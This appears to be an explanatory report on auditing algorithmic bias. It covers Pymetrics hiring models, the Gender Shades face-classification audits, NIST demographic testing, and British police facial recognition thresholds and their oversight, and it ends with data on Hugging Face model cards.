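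If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The first audit left out combinations of race and sex, but about 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

### How pooling hides a gap

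Suppose the tool in the example also screens applicants for a job B, and recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 70 of 100 Black applicants. Across both jobs, it recommends 100 of 200 applicants from each group. The pooled impact ratio is therefore 1.0, although job A's is 0.6. The higher recommendation rate for Black applicants to job B does not help those who applied for job A.

In this example two opposite gaps cancel out, but pooling can also hide a gap by diluting it. Imagine ten jobs with 100 white and 100 Black applicants each. In nine of them, 50 from each group pass. The tenth is job A, where 50 white and 30 Black applicants pass. In total, 500 white and 480 Black applicants pass, a ratio of 0.96. Dilution probably explains much of what happened at Pymetrics, since only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants.

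Bommasani and colleagues call a pooled figure "an improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the federal guidelines, which assess each job separately. New York City's law, however, lets auditors pool data from many employers. *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), by the auditing firm BABL AI, covers the Pymetrics tool in 2022, the last year of the researchers' data. The media company Paramount posted it on its website. BABL AI reviewed tests that Pymetrics had run on its models as a group. The impact ratios were 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the overall verdict was "PASS".

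The audit contains an apparent mistake that simple arithmetic reveals. One table shows 197,821 men, while another, which divides applicants by both race and sex, shows 237,416. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels for men and women in the first table. The mistake has little effect on the ratios, but the vendor, the auditor and Paramount all seem to have missed it before publication.

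BABL AI wrote that it "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'". Harver, which bought Pymetrics in August 2022, was less careful. It wrote that the findings ensure "our tools are fair and unbiased" in a public summary that accompanies BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* on the website of the bank Standard Chartered. Sarah Bana, a researcher on the 2026 study, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that buyers tend to take such audits at face value. Her colleague Rishi Bommasani advised employers to ask vendors for figures on each model, which they can do without waiting for a regulator.

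### Why both university studies can be right

Pooling explains why the company's overall figures looked good, but not why the two university teams reached different conclusions. Pymetrics tested each model separately before release, and Wilson and colleagues confirmed that its code did so. The more important difference is that the two teams based their evidence on different groups of people.

Suppose a model passes 50% of the white players and 45% of the Black players in the test group. The ratio is 0.9, and Pymetrics releases the model. The people who then apply for the job differ from the test group in age, education and experience, and the model passes 60% of the white applicants and 42% of the Black applicants. The ratio is now 0.7, so the tool has an adverse impact even though the code works as the auditors said.

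The two teams also used different cut-offs, and the size of a gap can depend on the cut-off. Pymetrics tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, while Bommasani and colleagues used a fixed score of 0.5. The first team looked closely at only a few models and said its conclusions did not extend to models Pymetrics had customised for particular clients.

The yearly retests should have caught models that passed testing before release but failed in use. Bommasani and colleagues do not say whether Pymetrics detected and replaced any of the models behind the 82 positions. If it did, the retests worked, though only after people had applied. Otherwise, either the retests failed or the company measured something different from what the study measured.

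Neither study shows why the gaps arose. Bana suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and notes that the balloon game may look different to someone living in poverty. Wilson and colleagues had already compared how racial groups played and found statistically significant differences in about 17% of the comparisons. Pymetrics trained its models on current employees, who may also have been a narrow group, but the researchers had no data on them.

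### What the findings leave uncertain

About 60% of the applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers could stop Pymetrics from asking. The figure therefore does not mean that most people refused to answer. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, since they had to drop positions with too little data and could not count affected applicants whose race was unknown. They are probably right about the totals, but the missing data could move the ratio for any single position in either direction, as in New York's audits.

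The data end in December 2022, before New York began enforcing its law, so they cannot show whether the law improved the tool. Many applicants were also outside the United States. Only 16% listed the United States as their country, though more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule can describe a gap in selection rates in London, but US employment law may not apply there.

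Even in the United States, adverse impact is not unlawful by itself. The next question in a lawsuit would be whether the games identify people who do the job well. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, considers this the central question for any screening device in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Wilson and colleagues left it out of their audit, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data to answer it. The four-fifths rule can show which positions deserve investigation, but neither study settles whether the employers had a good defence.

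### Rejection by many employers at once

An impact ratio compares groups at one employer or vendor, so it does not show whether the same person keeps failing at different employers. Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern because Pymetrics reused each applicant's game data for up to 330 days. Someone who applied to two of its clients in that time might expect a second chance but would be judged on the same games. In 42 cases, different employers shared the same model, so an applicant would get the same score at each.

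Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. The researchers compared these rates with how often applicants would be rejected everywhere if each position's decision were independent of the others. As a rough illustration, if every position independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected by all four (0.42⁴), and about one in 6,000 by all ten. The observed rates exceeded the researchers' more exact baseline for every number of applications.

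They then ran the same comparison on data from an earlier experiment, in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of total rejection in that experiment was close to what they would expect if each company decided independently. The researchers take this as evidence that a shared vendor causes the excess of total rejections at Pymetrics.

That comparison is imperfect because real people, unlike fictitious applicants, usually stop applying once they get a job. Those who apply many times will therefore include a disproportionate number whom earlier employers rejected. The group with ten applications was also small, at 522 people, and 84% of all applicants applied only once.

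A simulation largely avoids the first problem. The researchers asked Pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, whether or not those people had applied for the jobs, and obtained usable results for 939 of them. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so the software did not shut anyone out completely. But applicants cannot apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to models that had assessed similar applicants, that person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

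Some of this agreement between models may be justified, since a person unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones. The researchers could not tell whether it was, because they had no separate measure of applicants' ability. If the games measure ability badly, a shared vendor repeats the mistake at every client, and each client's bias audit could still produce good results.

### The access agreement and the vendor's reply

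The second study was possible only because Pymetrics volunteered its data. Bommasani and colleagues published their agreement with the company alongside their paper. Pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and remove its confidential information, and could ask for up to 30 more days to file patents. It could not veto the findings, and it had to let the researchers disclose enough about the data to report their results completely.

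The agreement gave the company other forms of control. Either side could end it with 30 days' notice. The researchers could not share the data without written consent and had to delete it within a day of the agreement's end, so other scientists cannot easily check the work. Pymetrics would also see negative findings early, so that it could start to fix the problems and have the paper record its efforts, though the paper records no such efforts.

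When Harver bought Pymetrics, it called the company "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments". As far as the press coverage shows, Harver has not publicly answered the findings. It did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment, and *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* reports that Marketplace could not reach it.

Harver's more recent audit does not fill the gap. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), which again gives a verdict of "PASS", predates the study by six months and concerns a different product, the Harver Platform. It covers about 285 applicants, only 12 of them Asian. Harver chose the cut-off for the test, and employers can set a different one. At Harver's cut-off, 85% of women and 93% of men passed, and when pass rates are that high, the ratio between them is unlikely to be low.

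No law required Pymetrics to open its records, and the agreement did not require it to act on the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms.

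## Gender Shades: published audits of commercial face analysis

Researchers could study Pymetrics only because the company opened its records. They can test some other products without permission, because the companies sell access to any software developer. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research ran 1,270 photographs through the face analysis services of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. All three services made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers published the results and named the companies. Within months each company had released a more accurate version, although no law required it to.

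### The 2018 audit

The services labelled each face as male or female. This task is called gender classification and differs from face recognition, in which software tries to identify the person. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) wanted to know how accuracy varied with skin type and sex together, but the usual test images contained too few darker-skinned women. They made up only 4.4% of the people in one set, released by a US government agency in 2015. A service could have mislabelled all of them and still labelled about 95% of the faces correctly.

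The researchers therefore built their own dataset from official portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and most people in the African and Nordic countries are at opposite ends of the skin colour range. A dermatologist graded the faces on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers called the first three skin types "lighter" and the rest "darker". The dataset, called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, was 45% female and 46% darker-skinned.

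The table gives the share of each group that the services mislabelled in April and May 2017.

| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first column would have missed most of the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but at least 61% of each service's mistakes. Skin type alone does not explain the results, since Face++ did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

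The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so image quality might have explained the gap. To check, the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and included both lighter and darker faces, and found much the same pattern. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled about 24% of darker-skinned women. The researchers expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, because official portraits have even lighting and show people facing the camera.

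### Naming the companies and testing again

In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru privately sent the three companies their paper with the company names left out, much as security researchers usually tell a manufacturer about a software flaw before publishing it. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at a conference two weeks later. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190 days.

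In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and a much smaller firm called Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2018 | Error on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
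| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. Microsoft and Megvii nearly closed the gap with lighter-skinned men, while IBM only halved it. IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas the researchers counted every answer. A customer who read only IBM's figure could easily have missed this difference in method.

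### Whether publicity caused the improvement

The audit very probably influenced IBM and Microsoft. Both mentioned it when they announced their new versions, and both improved most on the group that the audit singled out. Megvii said little, at least in English, but it too improved most on that group.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody ran this test on their systems in 2017. Their 2018 error rates for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier, but nobody knows whether Amazon's and Kairos's rates had improved or stayed the same.

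Raji and Buolamwini also chose the two companies deliberately, Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos was therefore already under some of the pressure that the comparison is supposed to measure. It knew about the problem and took it seriously, yet its software still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Perhaps companies act quickly only when an audit names them, or perhaps a small firm needs longer.

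If publicity did cause the improvement, it did so partly because IBM anticipated it. IBM released its new version two weeks after the first press report, probably too soon to have built it in response, but it had known since December that publication was coming. Bovens expects actors to behave this way when they foresee a bad judgement, although IBM may also have been working on an update already.

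A better score on these photographs does not guarantee an equal improvement in use. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the image set between the two tests, but the first paper described it well enough for a company to rebuild it from parliamentary websites and tune its software to those faces. There is no evidence that any company did so. Microsoft improved its results by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, and that should help with other photographs too. Raji and Buolamwini left for later work a test on a second balanced set of images, which would have shown whether the improvements extended beyond the first.

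IBM's remedy also created a consent problem. To get more varied faces, the company collected Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

### Sales to police

Campaigners soon cited the audit in the debate over whether police should use face recognition at all. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling the technology to police, as did Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran its own test, in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots of other people. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80% rather than the 99% that Amazon's documentation recommended for police work. The ACLU answered that a product with an unsafe default setting was dangerous in itself.

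Amazon did not restrict police use of its face recognition product until June 2020, when protests against racism spread across the United States and it suspended police use for a year. That month IBM also left the face recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress regulated the technology. The audits had supplied evidence for these decisions one to two years earlier, so the protests explain the timing much better.

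The companies have kept to these decisions unevenly. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft went further in 2022, announcing that it would withdraw gender classification, the feature Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. IBM partly retreated from its decision in 2023, when it agreed to build a system for the British government that includes face matching for immigration officers and police. It denied that this broke its promise, which concerned "general purpose" face recognition.

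American police departments could turn to other suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that about a tenth of them use face recognition. One of the most common products comes from Clearview, which collects face images from the internet. By March 2026, police in the United States had arrested the wrong person after a false match in at least nine documented cases. Most of the people arrested were Black. Some legislators have gone further than the companies did. San Francisco and Boston have banned police use of face recognition, and Montana and Utah require a warrant.

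### Repeated testing by the US government

Buolamwini and her colleagues tested the named products twice, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tests face recognition software continually. Companies submit their algorithms voluntarily, pay nothing, and can submit new versions later. NIST runs the algorithms on large collections of photographs that the companies never see, which makes it hard to tune a product to the test. It publishes the results under each company's name.

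NIST tests face recognition software on two tasks. In verification, the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, it searches a gallery of many people for a match. In either task, the software can mistake one person for another. This error, called a false match, can lead to a wrongful arrest.

In 2019 NIST published results for 189 face recognition algorithms. In verification, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The improvement in gender classification a year earlier was therefore little evidence of how well recognition worked. NIST advised caution in drawing conclusions from studies such as Buolamwini's, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*. Some algorithms did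 much better than others, and NIST (2019) found that the most equitable identification algorithms were also among the most accurate, so buyers did not have to choose between accuracy and equal treatment.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which presents the continuing results, explains how the agency measures demographic differences in verification. NIST gives each algorithm a single threshold, the similarity score above which two photographs count as a match. It sets the threshold so that about three in every 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match. It then calculates the false match rate separately by age, sex and region of birth, using region of birth as a rough substitute for race.

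The Federation of American Scientists analysed these results as they stood in March 2025. Across the ten best algorithms, false matches were on average about 23 times more common for people born in West Africa than for people born in Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times more common for women than for men. For the best algorithm, the false match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

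Estimates for groups as small as the last one are unreliable, and some of the gap may come from differences in cameras or from photographs filed under the wrong name. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation's researchers that, in practice, the difference between racial groups was closer to a factor of 1.5. The vendor has an interest in a low figure, but it may also know more about how customers use its product.

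Repeated tests also show how each company's results change over time. Among eight leading companies that had submitted at least four versions, Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed their gaps by region, sex and age. SenseTime's had widened, and the other four had mixed results. The same chief scientist said that NIST's tests had helped the company find and reduce differences between racial groups. This is some evidence that the tests lead companies to change their products, though only companies that want to use them that way.

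Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that group differences persisted in September 2026. A month later, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, NIST began requiring newcomers to its identification test to meet a minimum accuracy in verification. NIST can restrict entry to its test this way, but it still has no power over what companies sell.

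A buyer cannot read its own error rates directly from NIST's results, because they also depend on who is in the gallery. Patrick Grother of NIST gives an example in slides from June 2026, *Face Recognition*. A gallery contains 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software falsely matches two members of the first group once in 100,000 comparisons and two members of the second once in 10 million, and never confuses the groups with each other. The number of false matches to expect from one search is roughly

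people from the same group in the gallery × false match rate for that group

This gives 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 expected false matches per search for the first group and 80,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.008 for the second. A thousand searches for each group would produce about 200 false matches for the first and 8 for the second, so a hundredfold difference in the published rates becomes a 25-fold difference in false matches. If the gallery contained 50,000 people from each group, the same searches would produce about 500 and 5.

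Accuracy also depends on the photographs. NIST's demographic tests use images about as good as those used in passport checks, while police often search with stills from security cameras. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood. The police could have learned almost nothing from a good NIST result about how far to trust that match. Britain's police have tested the systems they actually use.

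### Products that outsiders cannot test

Reputational pressure worked on Microsoft, IBM and Megvii under favourable conditions. Anyone could run photographs through their services, so the companies could not prevent the audit or choose its data. Newspaper readers could understand the failure at once. Raji and Buolamwini also think it mattered that the audit named several competitors together, because none of them would want to be the one that failed to improve. The remedy was fairly cheap, since a company could retrain its software and keep selling it. Stopping sales to police cost more, and happened only after two more years and a protest movement.

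Few of these conditions hold for a hiring tool or a system that a shop uses to watch customers. Outsiders cannot run test cases through such systems, and the people being assessed may not know the systems exist. The vendors depend on the good opinion of a few corporate buyers, who may care more about price than about errors that affect other people.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for shoplifters, mostly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. Because of false matches, staff followed customers, told some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl. A test of the algorithm alone would have missed much of what went wrong, because Rite Aid had filled its database with poor photographs, barely trained its staff and never checked how often the alerts were wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, which can compel companies to hand over records, investigated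 and in 2023 banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its shops for five years.

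## Bias tests of facial recognition in British policing

British police forces, unlike Rite Aid, have repeatedly checked how often their facial recognition is wrong, in recent years with the help of the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. In 2024 the laboratory found that the software for searching the national police database returned false matches far more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. Police chiefs changed a setting, which greatly reduced the problem. A month later they changed it back because officers were getting fewer leads.

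### The match threshold

British police mainly use facial recognition in two ways. Live systems compare the faces of people who walk past a camera with a watchlist. Retrospective systems compare a still image of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone, with stored photographs. Both report a possible match only above a similarity threshold, as in NIST's tests, but the police can choose the threshold.

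A higher threshold reduces false matches, but the software then misses more of the people the police are looking for. Suppose officers search for 1,000 faces, of which 300 belong to people in the database. At the error rates in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), software set to a threshold of 0.7 would find 299 of the 300, but 228 of the other 700 searches would return someone who merely looks similar. At 0.8, it would find 297 and return 19 false matches. At 0.9, it would return no false matches but find only 276.

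Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, so a cautious threshold for one product may be a reckless one for another.

### The London trials

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six and published their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* in 2019.

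The software reported 42 possible matches at those six trials. Staff rejected 16 after comparing the pictures. Officers pursued the other 26 people, lost four of them in the crowd and checked the identities of 22. The software was right about eight and wrong about 14. Fussey and Murray could therefore verify only eight of the 42 matches (19%) as correct.

The force preferred a different figure, about one error per 1,000 faces scanned. Both figures can be true. If cameras scan 10,000 people and raise ten alerts, eight of them false, the error rate is 0.08% of faces but 80% of alerts. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are false.

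The trials were poorly designed for deciding whether to use the technology more widely. Fussey and Murray found that the force had concentrated on technical performance and had no clear plan for measuring whether the technology helped policing. The trials were also police operations in which officers tried to arrest people. The researchers thought it highly possible that a court would find the trials unlawful. The force called their report negative and unbalanced. In January 2020 it announced that it would start using live facial recognition in ordinary operations.

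### The duty to look for bias

South Wales Police twice used live facial recognition in Cardiff when Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was nearby. Bridges sued, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination.

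The judges had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but they objected that the force had never tried to find out. The vendor kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, and the court held that the force could not meet its own duty by relying on the vendor. The force also pointed out that officers checked each match before they stopped anyone. The court rejected this defence because the duty concerns how an authority reaches its decisions, and because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

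The ruling requires police to investigate bias but does not specify what they must do about it. A force that commissions a sound test, considers evidence of bias and keeps using the system may well have complied.

A year later the Metropolitan Police obtained government funding to test the accuracy and fairness of its systems (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The Met and South Wales Police both used an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that thresholds of 0.64 or higher gave no false matches, and therefore no bias, with a watchlist of 178,000 images. Thresholds between 0.60 and 0.62 gave eight false matches and no statistically significant difference between groups, but eight errors are too few to reveal anything except an extreme difference.

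Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of technology, told MPs that the test was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". Essex Police nevertheless relied on it when planning to set its live system at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the test of NEC's algorithm, whereas Essex used one from a company called Corsight. By March 2026 Essex had paused its live deployments because of possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

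### What the laboratory found in the national database

Police forces across the United Kingdom can use facial recognition to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. In winter 2023, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a laboratory test of the search algorithm, version 5.5 of a product from the company Cognitec. Forces make about 25,000 facial recognition searches of the database a month, according to the ministry's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings.

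The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for them in a collection of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. To measure false matches, it ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose pictures were not in the collection. The table gives the share of these searches that returned at least one wrong person.

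| Threshold | Right person found, if in the collection | False match, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
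| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, false matches were about a hundred times more common for Black women than for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the white women's rate seems to come from a single false match in roughly 800 searches. At 0.7, the rate was 72% for Black women and 15% for white women, which is a much wider gap but a ratio of only about five. Black men had few false matches at 0.8, so, as in Gender Shades, the worst results appear only when the data is broken down by race and sex together.

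The people at risk of a false match are those in the database. A search for a Black woman who isn't in it will tend to return other Black women, and police may then treat one of them as a suspect. The number of false matches in each group also depends on whose faces the police search for. The laboratory calculated each group's share of top-ranked false matches, at a threshold of 0.7, if the searches reflected the people police arrest. Asian men make up about 7% of the arrests it used but would make up 27% of these false matches. For Black women the figures are 1% and 9%, and for White men they are 69% and 29%.

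Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false matches but creates a different gap, because the software then finds 98% of the Asian people it should find, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. When the software misses someone, the police lose a lead and the victim may not see the offender convicted, but no innocent person is put under suspicion as a result.

Real searches are harder than the laboratory tests because the pictures are often worse and the national database is about a hundred times larger. At any threshold, the police probably get more false matches than the table shows.

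### The threshold goes up and comes down

The Home Office had some warning before this test. After an upgrade in 2021, its own tests recorded seven times as many correct matches, but also more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. Wilding and Boffey reported this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian published in December 2025.

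The laboratory shared its draft findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament. Ministers first heard of the bias that October, according to Jones (2026) in *Police*. Police chiefs learned of it in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit". The council reversed its order the following month, although it acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

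At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The published figures don't show how many of those matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, which suggests that many of the lost leads were wrong. But a blurred picture of the right person also scores low, so the police may have lost good leads too.

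Some evidence from Scotland supports the less flattering explanation. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, about 2%. If the rate were similar elsewhere, most of the possible matches in that 56% of searches would have produced no useful lead. However, the Scottish figure includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images, and police may not record every success. The council could have shown the chiefs what they were gaining in exchange for the extra false matches by rerunning a sample of searches at both thresholds and counting the correct leads that only the lower one produced.

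The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office writes that "at the operational setting" the algorithm returns the true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that happens only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. This suggests that the police use a threshold in that range. If so, the "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home Office says the bias arises includes normal use.

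### The defence, and the inspectors' findings

In a statement carried by the news site DESIblitz, the police chiefs' lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The argument is serious because a missed match can leave a violent offender free. The Home Office adds that a search result is intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at each possible match, and they must find other evidence before acting on it. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

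The laboratory did not test the human checks. In the London trials, at least 14 of the 26 matches that staff accepted were false, although staff had to decide quickly and an investigator with a still image has more time. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter, including whether the bias had affected anyone.

The inspectors published their report in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, they found that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence. Some acted without enough other enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred images and images of several faces. The chiefs had lowered the threshold assuming that officers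 would catch the errors, but the inspectors found that officers did not always do so.

Big Brother Watch also complained that police were not logging these searches, so a person could become a suspect without learning why. If so, the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that there were none.

### What the regulators knew

The ICO learned of the bias in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office received the draft findings. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, and asked for urgent clarity. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the ICO called on forces in August 2026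 to follow its recommendations on facial recognition.

Other overseers made similar complaints. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". William Webster, the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, told Wilding and Boffey that oversight depends on research being published promptly.

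The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, had objected to live facial recognition before the database findings became public. In August 2025 it received permission to intervene in a court case against the Metropolitan Police, arguing that the force's policy breached rights to privacy, expression and assembly. One of the claimants was Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner whom officers had detained for half an hour after a false match.

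The laboratory's findings reached the police chiefs, the actor in Bovens's terms, long before they reached a forum. The chiefs weighed false matches against lost leads in private. Forces that wanted more leads could argue their case, but the people in the database could not because they did not know about the decision.

### A new algorithm and a planned law

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same volunteers' photographs. On Idemia's scale, every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no wrong match above 3,051, so any threshold between those scores produced no errors for any group. At a lower threshold, where 2% of all searches gave a false match, the false match rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1%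 for white women. That gap was much smaller than the old algorithm's at a threshold of 0.8.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) describes the new algorithm as "without bias", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. Among 19 million faces, the closest stranger will tend to score higher than among 180,000, and poor images of the right person will score lower, so the range of thresholds that produce no errors may shrink or vanish. Police can also change the threshold again. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test leaves any necessary changes to the settings to the police "as a matter of operational policy".

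The replacement is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be operating in 2026, but now plans to make it available to forces from 2027. Upgrading the existing software may have reduced bias in the meantime, since Cognitec had already reached version 5.9. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, in Biometric Update, reports the company's claim that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. Cognitec has an interest in making that claim, and the laboratory did not test it.

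The government also intends to legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. Police would have to use technology that had undergone independent bias testing, and in extreme cases the body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The effect will depend partly on whether the body has a say over thresholds. In 2024 the police needed no outside approval to return to a threshold that an independent test had already called into question.

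## Experiments on whether model cards and labels change use and trust

Britain's police chiefs could change the system whose bias test they read, but most people who read a model card or see a certification label can only decide whether to use the product and how far to trust it. Detailed model cards may have increased downloads in one experiment, and labels raised trust in some studies but not in others. Fewer studies have tested whether people trust a system less when it performs badly.

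### What developers write

Developers share AI models on Hugging Face, a website that displays a model's description under the heading "Model Card". Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 models there in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

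| Section | Share of all cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

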